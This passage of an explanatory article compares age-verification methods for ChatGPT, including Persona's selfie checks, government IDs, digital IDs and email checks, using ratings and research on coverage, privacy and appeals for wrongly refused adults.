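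The main obstacle is that few people have digital IDs. In January 2026, Apple's wallet supported licences from 14 American states, and the EU was planning a digital driving licence for 2030. Google had introduced zero-knowledge proofs on Android, but only on a limited scale. Someone without a physical ID usually can't get a digital one, and people with modified phones may not be able to use one. The issuer can also cancel a digital ID remotely. Adults can help teenagers cheat by loading their own licence onto a teenager's phone or by lending out their phone.

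### How Persona's chief executive ranks the methods

Song rated seven of the methods in his slides for the Federal Trade Commission. He left the eighth, the reusable age token, unrated and listed it only as new. "Coverage" is the share of people who can use a method, and "assurance" is how confident a service can be that users are the age they claim. The last column shows what the checker learns, based mostly on Rescorla and colleagues.

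| Method for ages 18 and over | Coverage | Assurance | Ease of use | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie age estimation | High | High | High | The face |
| Government ID | High | High | Medium | Identity and other details on the ID |
| Phone | Medium | High | Medium | Phone number |
| Email | Medium | Medium | High | Email address and linked records |
| Credit card | Medium | Medium | Medium | Card number, usually postcode |
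| Database search | Medium | Low | Medium | Identity, or a detail that leads to it |
| Digital ID | Low | High | High | Only "over 18", if the website requests no more |
| Reusable age token | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | The result of an earlier check |

Song's slides include no percentages and no explanation of how he arrived at the ratings. He gives the only perfect score to selfie checks, which his company sells. He rates the assurance of age estimation as "high", while Lueks and colleagues rate it as low to medium. The two ratings may partly measure different things. A large buffer would justify Song's "high", but his rating for coverage seems to count everyone with a camera, including the young adults whom the buffer excludes.

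His "high" rating for government ID coverage is also generous. Rescorla and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 9 per cent of American adults had no valid driver's licence. Young adults, who are the most likely to fail the selfie check, were overrepresented among them. Song's view of digital IDs is more persuasive because it doesn't favour his main products. He rates them as highly as the selfie for assurance and ease of use, and lower only for coverage.

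### One route or several?

There is a good case for OpenAI's choice. Nearly every phone has a camera, and a selfie works even in countries where minors can hold credit cards and where mobile operators don't check ages. Using Persona means OpenAI doesn't need to hold the selfies and IDs itself. Adding other methods would also give teenagers more ways to cheat, since they could try each one until one worked.

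Rescorla and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single method is good enough and that services should offer several. They would let people choose the most private method available to them instead of imposing a fixed order like the one Persona recommends.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people aged 19 and a pass mark of 21, about 740 failed the selfie check, and 74 of those had no accepted ID. If OpenAI added an email check that could confirm half of the 74, only 37 would have no way to pass. Half may be optimistic, because people without an ID often have few other records too. If VerifyMy's figure of less than 1 per cent held for 16-year-olds, the email check would raise their chance of passing at least one check only slightly, from 6 to about 7 per cent. Adults whom the email check confirmed first wouldn't have to send a selfie.

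In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age, 38 per cent sharing a face scan or voice print, and 16 per cent giving card details. Elsewhere the paper says the survey found people more comfortable with face estimation than with an ID, so the order of those two is uncertain. Only 16 per cent were comfortable with software that guesses their age by tracking what they do online, which is close to how OpenAI's age prediction works.

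Although such guessing is unpopular, Lueks and colleagues consider it acceptable when a service uses only its own data. They advise against live selfie and ID checks by an outside company, because that company learns which service the person is using. So they would object more to the Persona check than to the prediction that leads to it. They argue that teenagers can get around both strict and lenient checks, for instance with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, so services may as well choose the less intrusive ones. This argument is less convincing for ChatGPT, because OpenAI predicts ages in most of the world and a teenager therefore gains little by appearing to be somewhere else.

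### What other services offer

Other large services also guess ages from behaviour and then ask for proof. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, estimates age from login details, activity and some outside data. People it takes for minors must verify their age to use its mature features. Reddit sends users it believes are too young to an outside age-checking company.

YouTube introduced a similar model in the United States in 2025 and said that adults it misjudged could verify their age with a government ID or a credit card. The card option helps adults who have no ID or don't want to send one, but it also lets some American teenagers with a card on a parent's account pass as adults, a risk that YouTube apparently accepts.

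### What a refused adult should be told

Even when adults can choose among several methods, those who are refused don't necessarily learn what went wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children, selected from 707 search results and published between 2020 and February 2026. For each check, they recorded the evidence used, what evaluated that evidence, what it established about age and what decision followed. A language model extracted these details, and researchers who compared them with the original texts found that 96.7 per cent of the entries needed no correction.

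Of the 85 publications in the review, 61 per cent discussed rights and access and 54 per cent privacy, but only 29 per cent discussed accuracy, error and fairness. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded someone, or what that person could do about it. A misclassified adult who has run out of attempts with Persona is in much the same position as someone wrongly excluded by one of those checks, although the review left out general identity checks for adults. Its percentages count how many publications discussed each topic, not how common the problems are.

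Ma and colleagues argue that institutions owe wrongly refused people an explanation and a way to appeal. They suggest keeping a record of how the system reached its result, which would make both possible without storing selfies and IDs. OpenAI could store "over 18, confirmed by passport" and delete the birth date. After a failed attempt, it could tell the student that her estimated age was below the pass mark, so she would know to try her passport next instead of another selfie.
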